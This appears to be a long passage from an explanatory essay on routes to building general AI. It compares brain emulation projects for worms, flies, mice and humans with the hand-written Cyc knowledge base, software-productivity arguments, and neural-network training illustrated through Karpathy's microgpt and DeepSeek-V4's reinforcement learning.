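The worm *C. elegans*, with only 302 neurons, should be the easiest animal to copy. John White and colleagues published its wiring in 1986 after some 15 years of work, much of it spent tracing neurons by hand on printed images. Their map combines several worms and has about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions. Nearly forty years later, sceptics quoted by Schons were asking how anyone could hope to emulate a bigger brain when there was still no convincing digital worm.

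OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, combined the map with models of ion channels and a simulated body. Its simulated worm can wriggle forwards. But scientists had measured only a few of the real worm's ion channels, so the project borrowed many values from other species. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals went only from the neurons to the body, so the simulated worm could not sense the results of its own movements.

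BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues released in 2024, closed that loop. It has 136 detailed neurons, 14 types of ion channel and 96 muscles, and it moves towards food in a realistic zigzag. The builders checked five of the model neurons against electrical recordings from real ones and estimated the others by grouping similar cells. They did not measure the properties of the synapses, but used an optimisation procedure to find values that reproduced the overall pattern of activity in calcium recordings. The ambiguity described for neurons A and B therefore occurs many times in the model. The model only moves towards food, whereas real worms also learn which smells go with food, avoid temperatures that they associate with harm, and sleep.

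Some of the missing information lies outside the wiring. Randi and colleagues (2023) used light to stimulate neurons in the worm's head and recorded how the others responded, measuring 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled differently from what the wiring map predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with. The worm makes more than 300 neuropeptides, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that includes them. The wiring itself can also differ in 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections between two worms of the same age.

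Another approach is to learn from neural activity alone, without using the wiring. Simeon and colleagues (2024) pooled calcium recordings from 284 worms and trained artificial networks to predict what the neurons would do next. The predictions stayed accurate for at most 20 seconds. For the type of network that scaled best, each doubling of the data divided the error by about 1.57. If that trend continued, predicting about two minutes of activity would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Recording that many worms is feasible, but a model that predicted two minutes of activity and left out the senses and body would still be far from an emulation.

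Zanichelli and colleagues blame the slow progress partly on missing tools. Nobody used optogenetics in the worm until 2005, and its body bends so much that tracking single neurons in a moving animal was hard for years afterwards. Schons adds that the projects had little money. The worm is also harder to model than its size suggests, because most of its neurons are thought to send smoothly varying signals instead of spikes. The failed attempts to model it are therefore weak evidence that larger brains can't be copied, but much better evidence that a complete wiring map is not enough, since researchers have had the worm's map for four decades.

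In 2023, a group led by Gal Haspel proposed systematically stimulating the worm's neurons to measure how every one responds to its inputs. The group expected this to take thousands of hours of experiments. The measurements would provide a rule for each neuron, like the rules engineers already had for each part of the 6502.

### The fruit fly

The best result from a wiring map comes from the fruit fly. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) modelled more than 127,000 neurons and about 50 million synapses, nearly the whole brain of an adult female. Each neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit, whose voltage V follows

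τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + I

Here V₀ is the resting voltage, I is the combined effect of the inputs, and τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks back to rest. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron spikes and V resets. The strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i is

wᵢⱼ = W × sⱼ × nᵢⱼ

where nᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from j to i in the map, and sⱼ is +1 if neuron j excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them. Software had predicted the sign from the appearance of the synapses. W is a single number that applies to the entire brain, and it was the only value that Shiu and colleagues fitted. They chose it so that making the sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second would drive MN9, a neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube, to about 80 per cent of its maximum rate.

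They then activated taste neurons and touch-sensitive neurons in the model, silenced others, and compared the results with experiments on real flies. The model was right on 91 per cent of 164 predictions about feeding and grooming, even though it treats every neuron as the same simple device. One prediction was that a little-understood type of taste neuron inhibits feeding, and experiments supported it. A companion study by Sapkal and colleagues used the model to find two ways in which a walking fly's brain makes it stop. Shiu co-wrote the 2025 report, which openly describes what he left out of the model.

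The model has no body, so the firing of its motor neurons has to stand in for feeding and grooming. It also has no gap junctions, does not learn, and treats dopamine and serotonin as ordinary excitatory signals. Its neurons are silent until stimulated, whereas a living brain is always active, and Zanichelli and colleagues say a fly model with realistic resting activity still has to be built. Feeding and grooming are also relatively easy tests, because they follow fairly direct routes from sensation to movement. Behaviour that depends on memory or mood would rely much more on what the model omits. Bossard and colleagues, reviewing the field in 2026, give Shiu's model as an example of how far spiking simulations have come, but they think such models still take too much computing to rerun with many different settings.

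Training can supply some of the values that a map leaves out. Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built a model of about 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system, with connections taken from electron microscopy. They did not know each cell type's time constant, resting voltage or strength per synapse, so they set these values by training the model to detect movement in film clips. The model's neurons developed properties already found in real flies, including a preference for movement in particular directions. This result depended heavily on having the right wiring and knowing whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory. Researchers can use this method only if they know what a circuit is for, which is easier to guess in the visual system than in most of the brain.

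A wiring map can also reduce the number of experiments. The fly's 140,000 neurons form about 2 × 10¹⁰ ordered pairs, too many to test one by one. Pospisil and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring only the 0.01 per cent of pairs that share a synapse, about 2 million. This works only if unconnected neurons have little direct effect on each other. Randi's results show that that assumption is often false in the worm, and nobody has tested it on a comparable scale in the fly.

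### Mouse visual cortex

No one has completely mapped the mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons. The largest piece mapped in detail is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain. It contains about 120,000 neurons, and software detected 523 million synapses in it. By January 2025, people had proofread just over 1,700 of its axons.

Yazan Billeh and colleagues at the Allen Institute (2020) modelled a column of this cortex before the full map was available. They used 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones, estimated the connections from many separate experiments, and adjusted them until the firing resembled electrode recordings. The model could take any film as input, converted into simulated signals from the eye. Its neurons had realistic firing rates and responded most strongly to particular directions of movement. But Rimehaug and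 colleagues (2023) found that the pattern of electric currents across the model's layers did not match the pattern in the animals. To reproduce the animals' pattern, they had to change the connection strengths, which the firing rates had not shown to be wrong, and add signals from higher visual areas.

Wang and colleagues (2025) predicted the activity of mouse neurons without a wiring map. They recorded 900 minutes of calcium activity from about 67,000 neurons while mice watched natural films, and trained an artificial network to predict each neuron's response. One part of the network estimated what reached the retina from the film and the pupil's position, and another accounted for the mouse's running speed. A shared core, trained on eight mice, processed the result, and a final layer converted it into predicted activity for each neuron. For a new mouse, they kept the core and retrained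 only the parts around it, which worked better than training a network from scratch. The network predicted responses to new films, and its artificial neurons matched the real ones' preferences for orientation and position.

Researchers can show this network thousands of films without needing a mouse, which makes it an excellent substitute in some experiments. It predicts how part of the visual cortex responds to a screen, but it doesn't predict the mouse's decisions or movements. It isn't an emulation, because nothing inside it has to correspond to a neuron's connections.

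### Brain-sized simulations

Supercomputer simulations approach the problem from the other end. They have enough neurons but use estimated or random values for nearly everything else.

The Blue Brain Project began in Switzerland in 2005 under Henry Markram, who said in 2009 that a human brain could be built in ten years. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which started in 2013 with about €1 billion for a decade, had related goals. Hundreds of neuroscientists protested in 2014 that its aims were too narrow and its management poor. The project later put more effort into shared tools and databases, and ended in 2023 without simulating a human brain.

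Blue Brain's largest recent model, which Reimann and colleagues published in 2024, simulates 4.2 million neurons of a rat's cortex. The team had no wiring map, so they placed model neurons at realistic densities, allowed connections wherever branches came close together, and removed connections until the totals looked right. To imitate a whisker moving, they injected current into the neurons that carry signals into the cortex. The model's response resembled recordings from rats, with timing that agreed to within milliseconds. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that such wiring is realistic only in a statistical sense. The number of connections can be realistic even if the model connects the wrong neurons.

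Later projects used larger machines:

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Machine | What it produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Brain, rat cortex | 4.2 million | 14.2 billion | Blue Brain 5 | Cortical responses to simulated whisker movement |
| Fugaku, mouse cortex | 9 million | 26 billion | 145,728 nodes | Cortical activity |
| K computer, human-scale cerebellum | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | 82,944 nodes | Firing linked to an eye reflex |
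| Digital Brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | Brain-scan signals and ratings of pictures |
| CerebroSim | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes | Resting activity |

A node is one of the many computers that make up a supercomputer, and a GPU is a type of chip used for graphics and AI.

Kuriyama and colleagues presented the mouse simulation in November 2025. It has the most detailed neurons of the larger models, covers the whole cortex of a mouse, and ran at about 7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. But it had no body to control, so it could not behave like a mouse. Schons knew of no rodent brain model that had controlled a simulated body.

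The cerebellum simulation came closer to reproducing a specific behaviour. Yamazaki and colleagues tested it on the reflex that keeps the eyes on a moving scene. The simulated Purkinje cells, the cerebellum's main output neurons, varied their firing between 50 and 80 spikes a second, within the range observed in animals. The simulation ran 578 times slower than real time, so a one-second reflex would take almost ten minutes to simulate.

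Lu and colleagues built the Digital Brain from three kinds of human brain scan. The scans divide the brain into cubes three millimetres wide, averaging about 2 million neurons each, and show roughly how strongly the cubes connect but not which neurons within them connect. Lu and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters until its output resembled fMRI recordings of people judging pictures. The correlation was 0.98 in the regions that received the input and 0.75 across the cortex. After further training, the model predicted people's emotional ratings of the pictures with a correlation of 0.655, which accounts for about 43 per cent of the variation.

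Those ratings are the closest any of the human-scale simulations has come to human behaviour, but they are little evidence that the model's neurons are right. The builders had fitted the model to scans taken during the same task, and those scans may contain much of the information needed to predict the ratings. A far smaller model fitted to the same data might do as well. The Digital Brain ran between 65 and 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often its neurons fired.

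In September 2026 a group in China simulated more than 100 trillion synapses, the lower of the usual estimates for a human brain. The run, described in *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), used 11.2 million processor cores on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. It sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which is 24 times Carlsmith's central estimate of what the brain's tasks need. The group used MRI scans to set how many neurons went into each part of the model and how likely the parts were to connect. The program drew the strengths and delays of the individual synapses at random and never changed them, so the model could not learn.

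The published results show simulated neurons firing at rest in a normal brain and in an epileptic one, where the excitatory neurons fire in more irregular clusters. Feng and colleagues were solving problems of scale, such as how to send vast numbers of tiny messages between processors without making the processors wait. They did not design the simulation to see, move, remember or speak, and it did none of these.

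One of their solutions shows how little information the synapses contained. Like Izhikevich's program, theirs can regenerate synapses from a random seed whenever a spike arrives, instead of storing them. In a test on a small part of the brain, regeneration and a more compact index together reduced the memory needed to 21.8 per cent of the original. Regeneration would not work for synapses that hold a person's memories.

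None of these simulations was close to correct, so they are not a fair test of whether a correct emulation would think. They do show that enough computing power and roughly brain-like anatomy do not produce intelligent behaviour without the right parameters. CerebroSim has more than 600,000 times as many neurons as Shiu's fly model, but the fly model made testable predictions about particular neurons because its connections came from an actual fly.

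### What the data would cost

Zanichelli and colleagues consider the shortage of data a more fundamental limit than hardware. Models need wiring, activity and molecular details from the same animal, and datasets that combine even wiring and activity are very rare. Feng and colleagues also call the scarcity of detailed recordings a key challenge for whole-brain simulation.

Mapping has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron, adjusted for inflation, or roughly $5 million in all. Recent work on larval zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. The saving came mostly from faster microscopes and AI that traces neurons. Mouse neurons are bigger and more tangled, and Schons estimates that they cost more than $1,000 each to map. At that price the whole mouse brain would cost $70 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a much lower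 estimate, that proofreading a mouse brain could cost upwards of $1 billion. Part of the difference may come from the choice of neurons, since prices usually refer to cortical cells with long axons, while about three-quarters of a mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum.

At $1,000 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $86 trillion. A system called PATHFINDER (2025) reportedly lets people proofread 84 times as much tissue in the same time. If the entire cost fell by that factor, the map would still cost about $1 trillion. A $1 billion map would require a price of about one cent per neuron.

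Copying a human brain would also require far more microscopes and storage. Twenty of the fastest electron microscopes, each with 91 beams, could image a mouse brain in about four years of continuous work. Imaging a human brain in ten years would take around 30,000 microscopes at current speeds. The raw images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, at least an eighth of the estimated 16 zettabytes of digital storage in the world in 2025. A recent compression method shrinks such images up to 128-fold without harming the tracing, which would bring a human brain down to around 20 exabytes, within reach of the largest data centres. The largest human sample imaged so far with visible synapses is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. The researchers had proofread 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells when they released the data.

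These estimates could fall quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues think fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, and better AI could take over most of the proofreading. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue in a gel until an ordinary light microscope can resolve its synapses. It could replace some of the expensive electron microscopes and also label important molecules. In 2025 Tavakoli and colleagues used it to reconstruct a small block of mouse cortex about as accurately as electron microscopy does.

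The cost of recording brain activity is harder to reduce. An hour of recording costs thousands to tens of thousands of dollars, according to Schons, and there are also physical limits that more spending would not remove. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can pick out single cells only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres of a mouse's brain. Schons thinks reliable recording of a whole mouse brain may not come until late this century, if ever. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a human brain will never be possible.

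Researchers emulating a human brain would therefore have to infer how most neurons behave from their appearance and the molecules they contain. Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to learn that relationship in worms, zebrafish and flies, where they can measure structure and activity in the same animal, and then apply it to mammals. Holler's finding about the size of synapses is encouraging, but it covers only one property in one part of the mouse cortex. Nobody has yet shown that a rule learned from small animals would give the right values for a human neuron.

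## Writing the program by hand

The builders of a hand-written program have to write out the knowledge it needs. The classic design stores this knowledge as explicit facts and rules in a knowledge base. A separate program, called an inference engine, applies the rules to the facts to reach conclusions that the builders did not enter.

Suppose Ann is holding a glass of water over the kitchen floor and lets go. To predict what happens, a programmer might write three rules:

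1. If someone lets go of an object, it falls.
2. If a glass falls on a floor, it breaks.
3. If a container of liquid breaks, the liquid spills.

The engine looks for a rule whose condition matches the facts, adds that rule's conclusion to the facts, and repeats. After three rounds, it has concluded that the water is on the floor. The engine can also work backwards, starting with the question of whether the floor is wet and looking for rules that would answer it.

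None of these rules is always true. The first fails if the glass is standing on a table or someone else is holding it. The second fails if the floor has a thick carpet or the drop is only a centimetre, and the third fails if the water has frozen. The programmer can add each exception, but the exceptions have exceptions too. For example, a table doesn't hold up a glass that is mostly over the edge. Exceptions can also conflict. Thin glass breaks easily and carpet protects it, so the programmer has to decide what happens when a thin glass falls on a carpet. Ten circumstances that may or may not apply form 45 pairs and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Most combinations need no special rule, but the programmer has to think about them to find the ones that do.

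Writing a program by hand is manageable in a narrow field. Companies in the 1980s built expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from interviews with specialists. Digital Equipment Corporation reportedly saved $40 million a year with one called XCON. But an expert system can't detect when a question lies outside its field. A medical program might diagnose measles if someone entered a description of a rusty car with reddish spots.

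### Cyc

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to give computers the common sense they lacked. His earlier program AM had rediscovered mathematical ideas, and its successor, EURISKO, had designed the winning fleet for a war game, but each eventually stopped producing anything new. He concluded that a machine needs a great deal of knowledge before it can learn much more. His team planned to enter that knowledge by hand until Cyc could read ordinary text. Cyc would then learn by reading, and eventually by doing its own experiments.

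The team first planned to encode encyclopedia articles, but soon switched to the facts that encyclopedias leave out because every reader knows them. In *A Large-Scale Investment in Knowledge Infrastructure*, Lenat (1995) gave the example that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

Putting even a simple sentence into Cyc's logical language takes some thought. For "John gave Mary a book", Cyc's builders treated the giving as an event and attached separate statements about who gave, who received and what was given. This let them add a date or place later without redesigning anything. A relation with only three slots, for the giver, receiver and object, would have had no room for either.

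Cyc also had ways to organise exceptions. Most of its assertions are true only by default, so "penguins don't fly" can override "birds fly". Others hold only in a particular context, so Socrates can be alive in 450 BC and dead today. But people still had to think of the exceptions. Cyc once inferred that a bronze statue would still be a statue after it melted, because bronze stays bronze when it melts and nobody had entered the fact that a statue has to keep its shape.

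Combining the assertions was also difficult. If 100 rules can apply at each step, a six-step argument has 100⁶ = 10¹² possible paths. Cyc's builders wrote more than 1,000 specialised inference engines, each fast on one kind of problem, and kept a general engine for everything else. The general engine was so slow that they switched it off in 2010.

Lenat kept raising his estimate of how much knowledge Cyc needed. According to WIRED's *CYC-O* (1994), it had risen from one million rules to two million and then to four million. In 1990 he expected Cyc to be ready in 1995 to learn by reading. In 2001 he expected volunteers on the internet to help it reach 100 million assertions by 2007, but it had only about 24.5 million in 2017.

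Yuxi Liu's 2025 history, *Cyc*, gives final totals of 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, or 15,000 assertions per person-year at nearly $7 each. New assertions became much cheaper after 2015, but Liu suspects that many of them came from business rules that clients had already written down.

Cyc was about as big a job as the one Turing described in 1950, when he thought sixty people might need fifty years, or 3,000 person-years. The programs were also roughly the same length. If Cyc's vocabulary has about a million terms, choosing one takes 20 bits, and an assertion that links three of them takes 60. Thirty million assertions then take 1.8 × 10⁹ bits, nearly twice Turing's 10⁹. Turing assumed that nobody would have to throw work away, but Lenat's team changed Cyc's language around 1990 and spent about 100 person-years entering a million assertions in the new one. Even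 allowing for this, too little programming does not explain why Cyc never came close to playing the imitation game.

### What Cyc could do

Lenat considered Cyc largely finished by the time MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that it was ready for commercial use. One customer, the Cleveland Clinic, had used it to answer researchers' questions about heart-surgery patients. Lenat later said this took 120,000 new assertions, but that 95 per cent of the assertions Cyc used in its answers were already in the system. If so, general knowledge entered for one purpose helped with another.

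But the clinic's researchers had to phrase their questions in restricted English and choose from the interpretations Cyc offered. Freely written text remained too hard for Cyc to read. In a 2006 test, only about half of its software's translations of sentences into its logical language were correct. Lenat and Marcus acknowledged in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023) that people still checked each assertion by hand before adding it. Cyc never reached the stage at which it was supposed to learn by itself.

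It is hard to say exactly why, because Cycorp, the company that owned Cyc, published little. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who both favour using explicit knowledge in AI, complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc. Outsiders could not tell how much of it was common sense and how much was specialised material for customers. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, a 2025 paper that favours commonsense reasoning, suggests that this secrecy may be why Cyc had little influence on other researchers.

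Liu calls the Cyc project a failure and finds no evidence that it ever had general intelligence. Stephen Wolfram (2023), who had never managed to use Cyc himself, was kinder in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*. He called it "a magnificent experiment" but thought it had shown that logic alone was not enough.

More than 50 researchers who met in 2025 were less certain about what Cyc had shown. In *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) return to Lenat's 1995 question of how far people could get with something simpler that lacked common sense, and they think it is still open. But they say that other methods, including neural networks, have made great progress on many of the jobs Lenat wanted Cyc to do, such as translation and understanding speech. They still want a shared store of knowledge that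 people can inspect, for work such as calculating income tax, where the rules are already available and mistakes are costly.

Cyc is the best test so far of whether a large team can write down common sense, and it gives little reason to think that another 2,000 person-years of the same work would be enough. It was only one design, though, and a more open project might have done better.

### Why large programs are hard to write

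Lanier blamed the trouble with large programs on brittleness. "Software breaks before it bends", he wrote in his Edge essay, and a single wrong character can stop an otherwise perfect program. As a program grows, it also accumulates old code written for other purposes, which fits badly with the new code in ways that are hard to find. Faster machines don't fix this. In 1990, Lanier's laptop took about an hour to index his files for searching. Ten years later, a far more powerful laptop needed all night, partly because disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connection to the disk.

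The software engineer Fred Brooks had made a more precise argument in his 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet*. He divided the difficulty of programming into two parts. Accidental complexity comes from the tools, such as an awkward programming language. Essential complexity comes from the job itself, and includes deciding exactly what the program should do in every case. If the essential part takes a share e of the effort and better tools make the rest s times faster, the whole job becomes

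1 ÷ (e + (1 − e)/s)

times faster. If half the effort is essential, even perfect tools can only double the speed. Brooks predicted that no single advance would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade. Deciding what happens to a thin glass on a carpet is essential complexity, and so was most of the work on Cyc.

Kurzweil replied to Lanier, also on Edge, that programmers were improving exponentially too, but more slowly than hardware. He estimated that software productivity doubled about every six years, while the computing power available for a given price doubled every year. He was relying on his own experience, in which his teams of three or four could do in a few months what had taken a dozen or more people at least a year 25 years earlier. If that means four people for three months instead of twelve people for a year, productivity rose twelvefold and doubled about every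 seven years, which is close to his estimate. His estimate is also compatible with Brooks's prediction, since doubling every six years gives only a factor of about three per decade.

But Kurzweil's figure measures how quickly people can build things they already know how to build. At his rate, productivity would have risen about 6,500-fold between 1950 and 2026, cutting Turing's 3,000 person-years to less than six months' work for one person, yet nobody has written such a program by hand.

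Kurzweil also pointed to speech recognition. In 1985, $5,000 bought a program that recognised 1,000 words if the speaker paused between them. By the time he was writing, $50 bought one that handled 100,000 words of continuous speech. This progress came partly from programs that learned from data. Moravec describes Sphinx II, a 1992 speech recogniser that learned its word detectors automatically from hundreds of hours of recordings.

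This fits Kurzweil's other reply better. He argued that self-organising methods, such as neural networks, can make a system more complex without making it more brittle, because nobody has to program its behaviour explicitly. For example, a small change to one weight in the digit reader changes its scores only slightly. Lanier was sceptical of one method on Kurzweil's list, genetic algorithms, which make random changes to programs and keep the versions that work best. He said that more than a decade of research on evolving software had produced some impressive isolated results but nothing that made software better in general.

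### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made the old argument's third step almost explicitly in their 2011 article *The Singularity Isn't Near*. *Existential risk from AI* quotes their claim that nobody can write the software without "a scientifically deep understanding of cognition". They expected this understanding to come slowly because of what they called the complexity brake. The more researchers learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it, and the more complicated their theories become. Allen had seen the difficulty first-hand through funding several attempts to put knowledge into computers, including some work at Cycorp.

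They were attacking Kurzweil's timetable. Kurzweil had told Lanier that programmers would learn what to write by studying the brain, and that detailed models of its several hundred regions were likely within thirty years. His best example was the work of Lloyd Watts, who had modelled more than a dozen regions involved in hearing. Using those models, a speech recogniser could pick out one speaker against background noise. Understanding part of the brain can therefore sometimes lead to useful software, but the regions involved in hearing are among the easier ones to study because researchers know what they are for.

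AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* breaks the argument into steps and lists three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate one, or create something equivalent from scratch. The complexity brake is a good reason to expect the first to be slow, but a weaker one for the other two. The enthusiasts who copied the 6502 chip did not need to understand how *Donkey Kong* worked, and someone can train a network to recognise digits without a theory of handwriting. Allen and Greaves were right that writing a mind by hand takes a deep understanding of minds, but that understanding is necessary only if people have to write the mind themselves.

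### What computing power can and cannot speed up

Moravec thought AI started slowly because its researchers had weak computers, not because the mind is complex. Computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers used machines that ran about a million instructions a second throughout those thirty years. From 1990 the power available to each AI program doubled every year, and by 1998 it was 500 times as high. Programs for reading text, recognising speech and driving cars improved quickly over the same period.

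More computing power also changed how people made these programs. Moravec observed that on slow machines, the best programs were those people had carefully written by hand. Faster machines could weigh so many possibilities at once that "learning programs adjust better than the overburdened programmers". For example, programs for reading printed text relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters in the late 1980s. A few years later they could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and by 1998 the best ones learned everything from examples.

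Cyc shows the limits of his view that computing power determines the pace of progress. Computers became vastly faster during Cyc's four decades, which helped its inference engines, but people still had to decide what to enter and check that it was right. Computing power can determine the pace only when a machine can use it to produce the contents of a program, as happens in training.

### When AI writes the code

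AI systems now write most of the code at the leading AI companies, so the speed at which people type no longer limits the length of a program. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis after working on it with the company's Claude model. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Its length shows how much programming has changed. It came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. At 40 characters a line and 8 bits a character, that is

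17,000,000 × 40 × 8 ≈ 5.4 × 10⁹ bits

or more than five times the length Turing expected for his program. At 1,000 bits a day each, without a day off, his sixty programmers would have needed about 250 years to write it.

Length can be misleading, however. Five days after the release, someone posted a version with only 76,000 lines, which Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, confirmed with computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The first version was more than 200 times longer than it needed to be. Lanier had warned in 2000 that some causes of bad software might remain even if machines wrote the code, because planning takes time and whoever is in a hurry will skip it. The first version's bloat is the kind of problem he had in mind. But people could trust the shorter version as soon as it passed the same checks, so in this case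 the bloat was fairly easy to remove.

People could use such a long proof without reading most of it. Mathematicians can state the Riemann hypothesis in a few lines of Lean, so they can confirm that the proof addresses the right question, and a checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. Reading the original at 200 lines an hour for 2,000 hours a year would take more than 40 years.

No one has either of these for a program that does everything a person can do. Von Neumann doubted that anybody could fully describe even the ability to recognise a triangle. Programmers can test ordinary software on sample cases, but a program that passes may still fail on a case nobody thought to include. With AI, one part of the work now takes very little effort, but how much that helps depends on how well AI can also do what Brooks called the essential part, working out what the program should do.

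An AI system could probably write 30 million everyday rules like the ones about Ann's glass for a tiny fraction of what Cyc cost. A computer could search them for contradictions, but it would not find an exception that was missing from all of them. Lenat and Marcus wanted to combine a language model with an inference engine, which would back up the model's fluent answers with reasoning that people can follow step by step. That might well make a machine more reliable. But a language model that wrote the rules would have learned its common sense from text that people wrote, so most of the knowledge in the rules would have come from training.

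## Training a system instead of writing it

To train a system, people choose a type of network, define a measure of how wrong its answers are, and collect data. A computer then repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to make the answers less wrong. The digit reader was trained this way with a single layer of weights. Language models are trained the same way but have many more layers. Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026), a 200-line program that learns to invent names, shows the whole process in a very small language model. Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, says he can't simplify it any further.

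### Learning to invent names

The program learns from a file of 32,033 first names. It treats each name as a sequence of tokens, the units that a language model reads and writes. It uses 27 tokens, one for each letter and one that marks the beginning and end of a name. "Emma" becomes the marker, e, m, m, a and the marker again, so the network has to make five predictions, first that the name starts with e, then that m comes next, and so on until the name ends.

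The network is a small transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models. It represents each letter, and each position in the name, with a list of 16 numbers. An attention step combines the latest letter with information from earlier ones. Another step processes the result, and a final one turns it into 27 scores, which the program converts into probabilities as the digit reader did. The weights for letters, positions, attention, processing and scores add up to

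(27 × 16) + (16 × 16) + (4 × 16 × 16) + (2 × 64 × 16) + (27 × 16) = 4,192

All of them start as small random numbers. If the network gives probability p to the token that actually comes next, its error, usually called the loss, is

loss = −ln p

The loss is zero if the network gave the right token a probability p of 1, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. An untrained network spreads its probability almost evenly over the 27 tokens, so its loss is about −ln(1/27) ≈ 3.3.

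At each step, the program takes one name, calculates the average loss over its letters and how each weight affected that loss, and then changes every weight slightly. After 1,000 steps, which take about a minute on Karpathy's laptop, the loss is around 2.37. This is equivalent to guessing among about 11 equally likely tokens instead of 27.

To invent a name, the program starts with the marker, draws a letter at random according to the network's probabilities, feeds that letter back in, and continues until it draws the marker again. Its outputs include "kamon", "vialan" and "karia", along with "anna", which is a real name. Training lowered the loss by adjusting the weights to reflect patterns that nobody had written as rules, such as that u usually follows q and that names rarely have three consonants in a row.

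### Changing two weights

The hardest part is working out how each weight affected the loss. In the digit reader, every weight connects a dot directly to an answer, but in a network with several layers, an early weight affects the answer only through the later ones. Backpropagation solves this by starting from the error and working backwards.

Take a network with one input and two weights in a row. The first weight, u, turns the input x into h = ux. The second, v, turns h into the answer y = vh. The right answer is t, and the error is E = (y − t)². If x = 2, u = 0.5, v = 3 and t = 5, then h = 1, y = 3 and E = 4.

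The gradient of a weight is the rate at which the error changes as that weight increases. Backpropagation first finds how the error changes with the answer, which is 2(y − t) = −4. Raising v raises y by h times as much, and raising u raises y by x × v times as much, so the gradients are

for v: −4 × 1 = −4

for u: −4 × 2 × 3 = −24

Karpathy compares this to multiplying speeds. If cycling is four times as fast as walking, and driving is twice as fast as cycling, then driving is eight times as fast as walking.

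Both gradients are negative, so raising either weight reduces the error. With a step size of 0.01, the program subtracts 0.01 times the gradient from each weight:

v = 3 + 0.04 = 3.04

u = 0.5 + 0.24 = 0.74

The network's answer is now 3.04 × 0.74 × 2 ≈ 4.5, and the error has dropped from 4 to about 0.25. Karpathy's code refines this method with Adam, which averages each weight's gradient over recent steps and adjusts the step size for each weight.

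Changing one weight at a time and rerunning the network would give the same gradients, but a network with a trillion weights would need a trillion runs for each step. Backpropagation finds all the gradients in a single backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as running the network forwards. Evolution has no equivalent, because mutations are random and are tested only by how well the animal survives and reproduces.

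### Rewards for whole tasks

A model trained only to predict text continues documents. To make it answer questions, companies train it by the same procedure on selected conversations. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the more successful attempts more likely.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how this works in a large model. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work, which means carrying out tasks of many steps with software tools. It then trained a single model to imitate all the specialists. The specialists learned by a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, which compares several attempts at the same task. In its basic form, the method gives attempt i the value

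Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) ÷ s

where rᵢ is the attempt's reward, m is the average reward in the group and s is the standard deviation. Suppose a model tries a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The program then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely.

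If all eight attempts fail, each one gets zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The builders therefore need problems that are hard for the model but that it can sometimes solve. They must supply the problems and a way of marking the answers, but not the solutions, so the model can find methods that nobody showed it.

Turing worried in 1950 that rewards alone carry too little information to teach a machine much. A model trained by rewards may get a single score for an answer thousands of tokens long, while a model trained to predict text gets a correction at every token. Learning from text first makes the model capable enough to earn some rewards.

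### What people write and what training fills in

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of the two models DeepSeek describes, has 1.6 trillion weights, which anyone can download. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many parts, so it uses only 49 billion weights per token. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens of text and other data.

DeepSeek's figures are enough for an estimate of the computation. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data for models in many languages, gives the standard formula:

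training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

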